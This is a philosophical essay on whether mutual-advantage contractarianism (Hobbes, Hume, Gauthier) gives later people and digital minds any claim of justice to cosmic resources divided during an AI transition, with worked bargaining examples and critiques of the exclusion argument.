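# Mutual-advantage contractarianism and the claims of later beings to cosmic resources

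## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Mutual-advantage contractarianism holds that moral claims come from the terms that self-interested parties would rationally accept because each of them gains. Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its classic form in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier developed the most influential modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The theory gives an unusually direct answer to the question of why anyone should be moral, which Arrhenius (1999) sums up in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* as "For your own good." Its best-known difficulty concerns people who are not yet alive. They can neither help nor harm the living, so it is hard to see what the living would gain from an agreement with them.

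Philosophers have mostly discussed this difficulty in connection with soil, oil and savings, but it also arises for a far larger stock of resources. Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all human work and to direct expansion into space. The period in which this happens is known as the AI transition, and the people alive during it are called present people here. They might divide the cosmic endowment among themselves. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. After the division, other people will come into existence, and perhaps digital minds (minds that run on computers) will too. Do these later beings have any claim to a share?

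### The size of the endowment

Current discussions use the estimate in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within that limit, rounds the figure to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and estimates that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among the roughly eight billion people now alive would give each person two and a half.

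That is an upper limit. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of travel speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord describes as well supported but unsettled.

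Around three galaxies move out of reach every year, but Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose only roughly 0.02% of the total. So there is no physical need to divide the endowment during the AI transition, and any urgency would have to be political. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take about 30 billion years, and almost everyone who could ever live among them would be a later being.

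People have nonetheless begun to work out shares. *If the stars were given out today* uses Ord's figure to divide the stars in proportion to present wealth, and gets about 4.4 million stars per dollar. The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation. According to the critical essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario's epilogue lets wealth from before advanced AI carry over into permanent property rights in space.

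### Bargaining, with small numbers

Contractarians begin by asking how people would fare with no rules and no agreement, a situation they call the state of nature. If two farmers, Ann and Ben, live in a valley with no law or custom of property, either can rob the other at harvest, so each spends half the day standing guard and grows half as much as the land could yield. Both would do better under a rule against robbery, and the worse things are without one, the more they would give up to have it. Hobbes thought the state of nature was very bad and concluded that people would submit to an absolute ruler to escape it.

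Such a valley need not have existed. David Hume objected to any theory that rests on a historical contract, because people are not bound by their ancestors' consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls this objection decisive. Modern contractarians therefore mostly treat the contract as a thought experiment about what rational people would accept.

Ann and Ben may need a rule even if both can see that peace benefits them, because they may face a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by informing on the other, though both do better if both keep silent than if both inform. Arrhenius uses the example of a shared cornfield, with payoffs that also create the dilemma for two people. Anyone who works receives two units of corn for every person working. Anyone who shirks receives the same amount plus three. In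 each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben works | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann works** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Ann shirks** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Ben works, Ann gets 5 by shirking and 4 by working. If Ben shirks, she gets 3 by shirking and 2 by working. Shirking is better for her in both cases, and Ben can reason the same way, so they end up with 3 each when they could have had 4. Contractarians propose that rational people would commit to cooperating with others who have made the same commitment, and that moral rules are the content of these commitments.

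The proposal works because Ann and Ben share a loss they both want to avoid. A generation that empties a mine and leaves nothing for people two centuries later gains from doing so and shares no loss with them. This is one way to see why *A Contract on Future Generations?* treats the problem between generations as more severe than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Two further terms describe what people bargain over. Say that Ann and Ben can produce 100 units together, while alone Ann would produce 30 and Ben 10. The pair of figures 30 and 10 is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. The remaining 60 units are the cooperative surplus, which is what the parties gain together beyond what they would have without agreement. Ann will refuse any deal that gives her less than 30, and Ben any deal that gives him less than 10. If they split the surplus equally,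 Ann ends with 60 and Ben with 40. (Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, keeps the largest proportional concession as small as possible and gives the same result in a case this simple.)

The outcome depends a good deal on the disagreement point. If Ben learned to produce 30 units alone, the equal split of the surplus would change to 50 each, although the total would stay the same. A capacity for harm can have the same effect. If Ben could trample Ann's crop and leave her with 10 units without a deal, the split would again be 50 each. The American philosopher John Rawls described this kind of outcome as "to each according to his threat advantage", and contractarians disagree about whether threats should be allowed to set the disagreement point.

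A third person, Cara, can neither work nor trample. Ann and Ben produce 100 units with or without her, so every unit she receives is one that Ann or Ben would otherwise have. If they care only about their own shares, they will agree to give her nothing, and on the mutual-advantage view they do her no injustice.

### Contractualism, and the difference between justice and kindness

Cara would fare better under contractualism, a different theory with a similar name. Contractualists hold that principles must be justifiable to each person as an equal, regardless of that person's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this line of thought to Kant and names Rawls and T. M. Scanlon as its leading modern proponents. Rawls imagines people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. Behind the veil, Ann doesn't know whether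 she will turn out to be Cara, so she has a reason to reject a rule that leaves Cara with nothing.

Contractualists also have trouble with people who live later. Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that Rawls lets the parties know they are all contemporaries, so nothing stops them from rejecting every duty to posterity. Rawls's early solution was to assume that each party cares about someone in the next generation. The field's vocabulary is also inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* applies the word "contractarian" to Gauthier, Rawls and Scanlon alike.

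A claim of justice differs from a reason of kindness in that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "We demand justice, but we beg for charity". If Ann keeps the 40 units she agreed to give Ben, she wrongs him, and he or someone acting for him may normally force her to hand them over. If she gives Cara five units a year out of affection and then stops, Cara may be hungry and disappointed, but on the mutual-advantage view she has no complaint of injustice.

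A duty can concern someone without being owed to them. Vallentyne draws this distinction in *Distributive Justice*. When Ann promises Ben that she will feed his dog, her duty concerns the dog, but she owes it to Ben. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, used a distinction of this kind to argue that much of the duty to provide for posterity could be a duty of justice with regard to future generations without being owed to them. A contractarian who denies that later beings have claims can therefore still accept that the living have duties about the future, including duties to one another. Later beings would still lack the standing to say that someone had taken what was theirs.

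### The exclusion argument

According to the exclusion argument, later beings have no claim to cosmic resources because they cannot bargain or reciprocate. The argument has four premises.

1. Only parties to a mutually beneficial bargain hold claims of justice.
2. To be a party, a being must be able to improve or worsen the prospects of the others.
3. Beings who do not yet exist can do neither.
4. A bargain among present people will settle who owns the cosmic endowment.

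It follows that later beings hold no claim of justice to any of it.

Premise 1 is the contractarian theory. Vallentyne attributes it to Hobbes, Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan, and calls it the most restrictive answer to who is owed justice. It excludes people who are very far away in time, many animals, young children, and anyone whose cooperation doesn't benefit the others. Vallentyne considers this "a rather radical view". Premise 2 is related to a Humean argument that questions of justice arise only where people's ends conflict, goods are suitably scarce and the parties have roughly equal power. Andreou (2017) examines that argument in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*.

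Premise 3 looks like common sense. Joseph Addison joked in 1714 that we are always doing something for posterity, but he would like to see posterity do something for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* adds that the imbalance of power is permanent. Among contemporaries the weak sometimes become strong, but people in the remote future can never retaliate against anyone living now.

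Premise 4 is a forecast, and much depends on it. Once later beings exist, many of them will be able to work, trade and fight, so they will satisfy premise 2 and can bargain like anybody else. But if premise 4 is true, every galaxy will already have an owner. Suppose that the 100 units are acres, and that Cara arrives in perfect health after Ann and Ben have divided them. She can bargain for a wage out of whatever her labour adds, but she has no way to make Ann and Ben reopen the division of the land, and her disagreement point is a life without any.

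Critics have challenged each part of the argument. Gauthier rejected premise 3, arguing that generations overlap, so people not yet born can affect the living through the people who come in between. Other philosophers reject it because they think later people do give the living something, if only indirectly. Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) reject premise 1, arguing that a valid claim of justice does not depend on the power to harm or benefit anyone. Others deny premise 4 because they doubt that the living have the authority to strike a bargain that binds later beings who had no part in it.

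Premise 4 could also fail to come true, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open. A narrower objection to premise 4 is that the living may influence the future but may not carry out an irrevocable appropriation, which means taking exclusive control of resources in a way later beings cannot undo. Another criticism disputes none of the four premises but applies premise 2 to the living, many of whom may have little to offer or threaten once a few people control advanced AI. Defenders of the division might try to get around premise 3 by creating beings whose values lead them to accept whatever share they receive. Critics of such engineered consent deny that it would make the division just.

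## Hobbes and Hume: justice among those who can harm or help one another

The first two premises of the exclusion argument go back to Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes traced justice to agreements between people who are dangerous to one another. Hume traced it to the usefulness of rules among people who have to live together, and described a kind of being we would owe kindness but not justice.

### Why equality matters to Hobbes

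Hobbes begins his political argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, by claiming that although some people are stronger or cleverer than others, the weakest can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others who feel threatened. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, and his evidence is that almost everyone is content with his own share of wisdom. When two people want the same thing, each can hope to win it, and each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes uses the word "anticipation" for this strategy of mastering other people until no power remains that could endanger you. Without a common power to restrain them, people live in a war of everyone against everyone, in which nothing is unjust and each person owns only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it.

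In the state of nature, Hobbes argues, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. A right in this sense is only a liberty, which puts no duty on anyone else. It is rational for each person to give up this liberty if others will do the same, and when people transfer rights to one another they make a contract. If at least one of them is to perform later, and the other trusts him to do so, the contract is a covenant. Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, so no action can be unjust where people have made no covenant. Even a covenant of mutual trust has no force until some power can compel both sides to keep it.

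Ann's position shows why rough equality matters. Hobbes holds that every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, so Ann will want something in return for giving up her liberty to raid her neighbours. A neighbour can offer to give up the same liberty, but that offer is worth only as much as the harm the neighbour could otherwise do. If Ben could destroy 20 units of her crop each year, Ann gains from any truce in which she gives up less than 20 units a year. Cara can destroy nothing, so Ann would lose something by a truce with her and gain only the safety she already has. Ann therefore has no reason to offer Cara terms, even if she wishes her no harm.

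Hobbes describes the opposite extreme in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, where he explains why God can rule without anyone's consent. People set up rulers by agreement because nobody was strong enough to rule by force. If there had been a man of "power irresistible", Hobbes writes, he would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. The same reasoning would apply to any person or group that became strong enough.

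Hobbes qualifies this by saying that even if nature had made people unequal, everyone should treat the others as equals, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. A stubborn refusal to accept less can therefore partly substitute for actual strength, but later beings cannot yet refuse anything.

### Covenants, and those who cannot make them

A covenant needs acceptance as well as a motive. Hobbes says people cannot make covenants with beasts because beasts do not understand speech and so can neither accept nor transfer a right. In *Of Civil Laws* he likewise writes that there is no law over "natural fools, children, or madmen", because they never had the power to make a covenant or understand its consequences. The passage concerns what such people owe, and implies that their conduct is neither just nor unjust. Hobbes does not say there that others may treat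 them as they please, but on his definition of injustice it is hard to see which covenant would forbid such treatment.

Later beings do not fit this description well, since most of them will presumably understand covenants as well as anyone does now. But nobody today can find out whether they accept one. Hobbes raises a similar problem about covenants with God. He thinks they are impossible except through someone God has authorised to speak, because otherwise we cannot know whether God accepts. Anyone who volunteered to bargain for later beings would lack such authority.

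The lack of a covenant also works against present people. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so present people who divide the galaxies among themselves do no injustice to later beings, to whom they have promised nothing. But later beings will have promised nothing either, so they would do no injustice by taking the galaxies back. Hobbes's premises therefore give present people the liberty to take what they can, but not a title that newcomers have to respect. His account of parents' dominion over their children closes part of this gap.

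Later beings could still benefit from covenants that others make. Hobbes separates injury, a wrong done to the person one has covenanted with, from damage, which may fall on somebody else. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, he injures the master, and the damage falls on the stranger. Present people could likewise covenant with one another to leave half the galaxies untouched. Someone who then seized them would injure the other parties and only damage the beings who might have lived there. This is an early version of the distinction that Hubin later applied to posterity. Hobbes also allows for free gifts, which people make out of compassion or in the hope of friendship, reputation or a reward in heaven. The recipient has a right to such a gift only once it has passed.

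### The Fool

Hobbes has a character he calls the Fool raise an obvious challenge to his theory. The Fool accepts that covenants exist and that breaking them is called injustice, but asks why a reasonable person should not break one when doing so benefits them. The Fool's best case is a breach that gains someone so much, such as seizing a kingdom, that they can ignore the power of other people.

Hobbes first replies that it is unreasonable to do something that can be expected to end in ruin, even if luck saves the person who does it. Second, nobody survives a state of war without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in a group only if the others fail to notice this, which he cannot count on. A rebel who seizes a throne also teaches others to do the same to him.

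This answer works well for anyone who needs allies, but much less well for someone who no longer needs them. It also offers later beings little protection. If Ann breaks her word to Ben, her allies have reason to shun her, because they could be next. But if she takes land that unborn people might have wanted, she has broken no agreement and has given her allies no evidence that she would cheat them.

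### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume rejected the historical contract, but he too explained justice by its usefulness. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that public utility is the sole origin of justice, and he tests the claim by imagining conditions in which rules of property would be useless. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would call anything his own. If people cared as much about their neighbours as about themselves, they would need no boundary markers between their fields. Extreme want also suspends the rules. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owned it. A decent man who falls among ruffians must arm himself with any sword within reach. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce but work can increase them, and people are partial to themselves and their friends but able to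 see the advantage of fair dealing.

Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice. In *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, Brandstedt (2015) summarises them as moderate scarcity, relative equality of power and mutual disinterest, meaning that the parties take no interest in one another's interests.

Hume's reasoning counts against dividing what is abundant. He observes that people leave air and water in common, and that nobody would have claimed exclusive dominion over the ocean if the advantages of navigation had been inexhaustible. The cosmic endowment may seem abundant too, since there are two and a half galaxies for every living person. On Hume's account, dividing them makes sense only if they are scarce, either because some present people want enormous amounts or because later beings will have uses for them.

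### A species too weak to resist

The passage closest to the exclusion argument comes a few pages later. Hume imagines a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, whatever we did to them. He says the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. They could own nothing against our will, and only our compassion would hold us back. Hume's reason is that justice would be useless here, since the stronger side suffers no inconvenience from using its power.

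*Hume on Resentment* notes the oddity that Hume, in this passage, describes the relationship in social terms, such as command, obedience and possession, yet denies that it is a society. The paper explains that true society is limited to rough equals, whose interests help to determine the conventions from which duties of justice arise. The weaker creatures live under rules they had no part in shaping.

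Hume says we would be bound to gentle usage, so it is more than an optional favour. It would presumably rule out cruelty to later beings, and might require leaving them enough to live well. But it gives them no secure holdings. A community that lived in somebody's galaxy on these terms would depend on the goodwill of the owner and of whoever owned it next. Compassion also tends to be weaker towards strangers, and Hume says we are naturally partial to ourselves and our friends.

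Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. He is more critical when he turns to human beings. He writes that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that their relation to the Indians was the same, and they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. In many nations, he adds, men have reduced women to something like slavery, but women have commonly managed to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. These examples give a practical reason for caution about the argument, because the stronger side usually decides who counts as too weak to matter and benefits from that decision.

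### Whether later beings resemble that species

Later beings, like Hume's creatures, cannot now retaliate for anything present people do to them, and Hume thought this inability decisive. In some ways later beings are even worse off. Hume's creatures live among their masters, who see them and may come to pity them. The living can also influence what later people will want, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whereas Hume's creatures already exist when their masters encounter them.

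But Hume describes a power "firmly established in nature", whereas present people's power over later beings may not last. Later beings may come to outnumber present people and may be more capable, particularly if some of them are digital minds. No retaliation can reach present people if they have all died by then, but later beings will be able to make present people feel their resentment if some are still alive, or if present people care what becomes of their heirs and of the institutions that guard their property.

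Suppose Cara is a baby when Ann and Ben divide the land, and that at twenty she will be strong enough to destroy 40 of their 100 units every year. At that point Ann and Ben will gain from any settlement in which they give up less than 40 between them. Because they can foresee this while she is a baby, they have a reason to promise her a share, but also a reason to make sure she never becomes strong, which Hobbes would recognise as anticipation. The power that later beings will have therefore protects them only if the living cannot keep them weak, or would lose too much by doing so.

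Hume was more hopeful about how justice spreads. He writes that its rules begin within a family, extend to a whole society when families unite, and then extend to several societies once they find it useful to deal with one another. Later beings would presumably come under these rules as they began to trade with the owners of the galaxies. They might then challenge the original division by appealing to Hume's view that the only purpose of property laws is the good of mankind. He admits that every departure from equal shares takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. He still rejects equal division because he thinks it would be impossible to maintain and would ruin industry, and he thinks property should pass to children and relations because that is useful too. A follower of Hume could defend inherited galaxies this way, but would have to show that the inheritance was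 still useful to a population made up almost entirely of later beings.

### Silkworms and butterflies

Hume discusses how one generation follows another in *Of the Original Contract*, but his subject is obedience to government. He argues that if human generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do, each new one could choose its own constitution without regard to its ancestors. Because people die and are born every hour, he concludes that newcomers should, for the sake of stability, conform to the established constitution and change it only gradually. Gauthier later used this overlap between generations to argue instead that the living have to take their successors into account.

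Anyone defending an old division can also draw on the essay. Hume argues that most governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that people came to regard them as legitimate because they had ruled for a long time. Later beings might come to regard the first owners of the galaxies in a similar way. But Hume denies that such acceptance is consent. A poor man who stays in his country because he cannot afford to leave has no more agreed to its government than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep has agreed to obey its captain.

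### What later readers added

Neither philosopher set out a theory of what the living owe to posterity. Hobbes asked how people who could kill one another might live in peace, and Hume's weaker species was a thought experiment about contemporaries. In the twentieth century, other writers extended the reasoning to future generations. Brandstedt quotes Rawls's 1971 remark that between generations "the question of justice does not arise", although Rawls went on to seek a principle of saving. In 1978 Brian Barry wrote that if Hume's conditions are correct, "things look black for future generations", and took this as a reason to reject the conditions.

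These readers also worried about scarcity. Hubin argued that Hume's conditions could hold for every generation only if people kept finding new sources of energy and materials or learned to live within a steady supply. Access to billions of galaxies would delay that problem for a very long time, which leaves unequal power as the main obstacle.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Jan Narveson, a contractarian in the Hobbesian tradition, argues in *Duties to Future Generations* that we cannot seriously maintain that we have obligations to future generations, because of two asymmetries between the living and the unborn, one of existence and one of knowledge. David Heyd, whom Brandstedt also discusses, thinks the duty that remains is to preserve the value of justice, and that this duty is not itself a principle of justice.

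Brandstedt wants to keep Hume's idea without ruling out justice towards later generations. He reads the circumstances of justice as a description of the practical problem that justice solves, and argues that the problem has changed. People now plan, invest and build with the future in mind, and many of them object when others ignore the interests of those who will live in it, so this neglect causes conflict among the living. On this reading, the equality that matters is between present people who care about the future and those who do not. Justice towards later generations is possible as long as the second group cannot dominate the first. Brandstedt offers this as a conjecture that needs empirical support, and that support might not hold through the AI transition. If a few people who cared little about the future gained overwhelming power, later beings would lose the protection that his account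 gives them.

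## Gauthier: a bargain over the gains from cooperation

Hobbes warned the Fool that people who break covenants lose the allies they need. Hume was less confident, admitting that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy a similar character, the "sensible knave", who keeps his word as a general rule but breaks it whenever he can profit safely. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) quotes this admission and sets out to do better.

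Gauthier makes his full attempt in *Morals by Agreement*. He assumes only that people are rational and want to satisfy their own preferences, whatever these are. He first argues that such people have reason to accept constraints on the pursuit of their own interests. He then works out which terms they would accept, and finally what starting point they would have to bargain from.

### Why a self-interested person would accept constraints

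In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) distinguishes two kinds of choice. In parametric choice, a person treats her surroundings as fixed, as a farmer does when she decides whether to cut hay before it rains. In strategic choice, her surroundings include other people who adjust their behaviour to what they expect her to do. Gauthier thinks that simple maximising, or always taking the option that best serves one's own ends, works well in parametric choice and badly in strategic choice.

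The problem Ann and Ben face also arises in larger groups. Gauthier imagines ten people, each of whom can pay $5 for a unit of some public good worth $1 to every member of the group. If everyone pays, each person comes out $5 ahead. But each payment brings the payer only $1 back, so a maximiser never pays and nobody gains. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler who punishes free-riders, which is expensive. Gauthier instead looks for a remedy in people's own dispositions.

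Gauthier calls it conditional cooperation in the lecture and constrained maximisation in the book. A constrained maximiser does her part in a mutually beneficial arrangement when she expects the others to do theirs, even if she could gain more by cheating. When she expects them to cheat, she acts in her own interest. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most in each situation.

In the shared cornfield, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will both work and get 4 units each. If Ann is a straightforward maximiser and Ben can tell, he will shirk too, and she will get 3. She makes the best choice open to her, but her disposition has already excluded her from the cooperation that would have given her 4. Gauthier stresses that this reasoning applies even to a single encounter, so it does not depend on building a reputation.

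This depends on Ben being able to tell which disposition Ann has. If nobody could detect anyone else's disposition, Ben would have to treat an honest Ann and a dishonest Ann alike, and the dishonest one would do better. In the book Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", so others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p*, a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*, and constrained maximisers make up a fraction *r* of the population. With the payoffs from the earlier cornfield table, a constrained maximiser can expect 3 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* units and a straightforward maximiser 3 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. So *p* must be more than three times *q* if half the population are constrained maximisers,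 and more than eleven times *q* if only a tenth are.

So honesty is advantageous where honest people are common or good at spotting cheats. Gauthier accepts that this is an empirical matter, and adds that people who want to cooperate have a reason to become better at reading others and to make themselves easier to read. He also considers the objection that it would be more rational to pretend to be honest. He replies that pretending may fail or may be too great a strain, but he does not deny that it can sometimes be the rational policy.

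The argument is much harder to extend to later beings. Ann has a reason to constrain herself because Ben's behaviour depends on what he detects in her. Someone born three hundred years from now may know how Ann behaved, but cannot respond by withholding cooperation from her. Ann's choice towards that person is effectively parametric, and Gauthier sees nothing irrational in simple maximising in such cases.

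### The terms of the bargain

Many arrangements can leave everyone better off, so people who are ready to cooperate still have to choose among them. Gauthier models this choice as an ideal bargain. Each person starts from the disagreement point and claims as much of the surplus as she can. Because the claims add up to more than there is, each person then has to concede something. Gauthier measures the size of a concession relative to what the person had at stake:

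relative concession = (claim − offer) ÷ (claim − disagreement payoff)

A person's relative concession is 0 if she gets her whole claim and 1 if she gets no more than she would have had without an agreement. Under minimax relative concession, the parties choose the arrangement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In each of the two cases below, Ann and Ben can produce 100 units together.

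| Disagreement payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Claims | Outcome | Ann's concession | Ben's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 | (100 − 50) ÷ (100 − 0) = ½ | (100 − 50) ÷ (100 − 0) = ½ |
| 60, 0 | 100, 40 | 80, 20 | (100 − 80) ÷ (100 − 60) = ½ | (40 − 20) ÷ (40 − 0) = ½ |

In the second case Ben can claim only 40, because Ann would refuse any deal that left her with less than 60. If Ann got 70 and Ben got 30, Ann's concession would rise to three quarters.

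In both cases the rule splits the surplus equally, but it gives unequal shares when one party can gain more than the other. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are zero again, but Ben can store only 50 units and any more would rot. Ben can now claim 50 and Ann 100. The rule gives Ann about 67 units and Ben about 33, because each then concedes a third of their claim. An equal split would require Ann to concede half of her claim and Ben nothing.

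Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that the parties cannot agree unless somebody concedes at least the minimax amount. They are all rational in the same way, so if conceding that much were irrational for one, it would be irrational for all, and they would lose the surplus. Nobody has a reason to concede more than agreement requires. He also considers the result fair. The fraction of her possible gain that a person receives and the fraction she concedes add up to one, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest proportional gain.

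### Why someone who adds nothing gets nothing

Suppose Cara joins them but adds nothing to the 100 units, and each of the three would have nothing alone. If Cara could claim the full 100, as the other two can, the rule would give each of them a third. Gauthier's 1979 definition of the largest possible claim does not clearly prevent her from claiming that much, because it allows a person to claim whatever would leave the others slightly better off than they would be with no agreement.

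But Ann and Ben have no reason to accept such a claim, since they can leave Cara out and take 50 each. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier therefore limits each person's claim to the part of the surplus that she helps to produce. Cara adds nothing, so her claim is zero. Because she has nothing to gain and nothing to concede, the formula for her relative concession becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

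Even a small contribution would change this. If Cara added 10 units by weeding, she could claim 10. Ann and Ben could each claim the whole 110, because neither can grow anything without the other. The rule would give Cara about 4.8 units and Ann and Ben about 52.6 each.

The exclusion argument rests on this limit on claims. A being who does not exist when the parties strike their bargain adds nothing to what they are dividing, so its claim is zero. Gauthier accepts this consequence in *Morals by Agreement*, where he places animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality tied to mutuality.

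People can also fall outside the bargain after years of contributing. Etieyibo (2009), in *David Gauthier's Moral Contractarianism and the Problem of Secession*, considers productive members of a society who become unproductive. On Gauthier's theory, the better-off have no reason to keep cooperating with them and may as well secede. Etieyibo sees this as a failure of the theory and proposes an account of rationality that also counts the value people place on cooperating itself. It could then be rational to support people who have nothing to offer, but only for those who value cooperating with them. Later beings would likewise depend on whether present people value cooperating with them.

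### The starting point and the Lockean proviso

The bargaining rule takes the disagreement point as given, so a bully can gain a larger share. Ben's power to trample Ann's crop changed a 60–40 split into an equal one. In 1979 Gauthier described a much worse case. The Purple People, who live on an island and manage its resources well, discover the Green People on another island, whose society is close to collapse. The Greens cannot cross the ocean or retaliate, and the two islands together could not support everyone at the Purple standard of living. A Purple faction, the Hobbists, proposes to kill the Greens and take their resources.

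If the disagreement point is whatever would happen without an agreement, the bargain gives the Purples no reason to refuse to kill the Greens. Gauthier thought that killing them would be wrong even if the Purples had no sympathy for them. To justify this, he needed a constraint on the disagreement point, and he admitted that his argument from mutual advantage did not provide one.

In the book he tries to use the Lockean proviso to supply it. John Locke held that people may take unowned land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The American philosopher Robert Nozick interpreted this to mean that taking something must not worsen other people's situation. Gauthier (1986) adapts Nozick's version into a ban on bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others, and applies it before bargaining begins. He therefore rejects James Buchanan's starting point, the outcome when no one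 cooperates, and the economist John Harsanyi's, which the parties' threats determine.

Gauthier's reason is that people will not keep an agreement that rewards past coercion. Suppose Ann agrees to give Ben 10 extra units because he used to trample her crop. Once he has stopped, she has no reason to keep giving them to him unless he is ready to start again, in which case they have not really left the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that the parties will comply only if they reached their starting positions without coercion. Under the proviso, Ben's trampling does not count, so the split returns to 60 and 40.

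This defence works for Ann because Ben wants her willing cooperation. It is less convincing for the Greens. The Purples want nothing from them and need not worry about whether they will comply, yet theirs was the case that showed why Gauthier needed a proviso. (A similar dispute over the starting point arises among the living if one party controls advanced AI.)

### Could the proviso protect later beings?

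The proviso forbids only gains that a person makes *through* worsening someone else's position, so taking a galaxy for oneself does not violate it merely because later beings seem to be left worse off than if the galaxy had stayed open to them. Weikard (1997), in *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice*, illustrates this with an example from Gauthier's book. A woman lives upstream on a river and a man downstream, and both live on the fish they catch. She violates the proviso if she takes his fish. If she dumps her waste in the river because that is the cheapest way to get rid of it, his catch falls, but she does not violate the proviso, because she would gain just as much if nobody lived downstream. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, points out that on this reasoning someone could inadvertently kill a person by poisoning the river and do no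 moral wrong.

But if the two begin to trade fish for corn, her waste alters the terms of trade in her favour, so she gains from his loss. The proviso then applies, and she has to compensate him.

Present people are upstream of everyone who comes later. A person who claims a galaxy would gain just as much from it if nobody who wanted it were ever born, so the claim alone does not violate the proviso. This changes if later beings work for the owner or trade with them. Weikard observes that the more resources an older generation owns, the stronger its position when it trades them for a younger generation's labour. The proviso then limits what the older generation may take, or requires it to pay compensation.

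This is probably the most that later beings can get from Gauthier's proviso, and they get it only if they deal with the owners. Gauthier believes such dealings link all generations, because each overlaps with the next. But owners who needed nobody's labour would be in the position of the upstream woman before trade began.

It is also unclear how much compensation they would have to pay. Gauthier says it should cover the costs they have displaced onto others. Weikard argues that this is circular, and cites the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that whichever party has the right, the other bears a cost. If the downstream man has a right to clean water, the woman bears the cost of disposing of her waste another way. If she has a right to dump it, he bears the cost of catching fewer fish. We can say who has displaced a cost onto whom only after deciding who has which right, but the proviso was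 supposed to settle those rights. The same is true of galaxies, since leaving them open imposes a cost on present people who want them, and taking them imposes a cost on later beings.

*Morals by Agreement* may also fail to justify the owners' rights. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the principles Gauthier relies on give people extensive liberties to use physical materials but few rights against interference by others. If so, someone who reached a galaxy first could use its stars but might have no right to keep newcomers away from the unused ones. Premise 4 of the exclusion argument requires ownership that later beings must respect, so this objection would help them more than the compensation rule would.

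Other followers of Locke ask more of people who take unowned resources. According to *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, almost all libertarian theories that let people appropriate resources without anyone's consent require them to leave "enough and as good" for others. Weikard concludes that nobody is entitled to more than an equal share of the initial resources. If later beings are also entitled to a share, present people could not divide all of these resources among themselves.

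### Sauvé on resources and saving

Sauvé tests Gauthier's theory on ordinary natural resources. Gauthier proposes to judge a society's development by its material well-being, breadth of opportunity, average lifespan and population density. Sauvé notes that this list omits the society's ability to sustain its standard of living. Gauthier gives three arguments that people who lived by his principles would find policies that deplete resources unreasonable, but Sauvé contends that none gives such people a motive to use resources at a sustainable rate.

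Part of the difficulty comes from constrained maximisation, which works among contemporaries because each person cooperates only if the others do. Sauvé argues that the same condition prevents cooperation between generations. If each generation will save for its successors only when earlier generations have saved too, no generation will ever start saving.

Gauthier's restrictions on monopoly do not solve the problem either. They cover initial acquisition and inheritance, but Sauvé points out that a market may gradually use up a resource until only one owner has any left. The restrictions would apply to dividing the cosmic endowment, since that would be an initial acquisition. But they would not stop present people from dividing every galaxy equally among themselves, leaving none for later beings. Sauvé concludes that just and rational policies on resources would require a substantially different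 conception of property rights.

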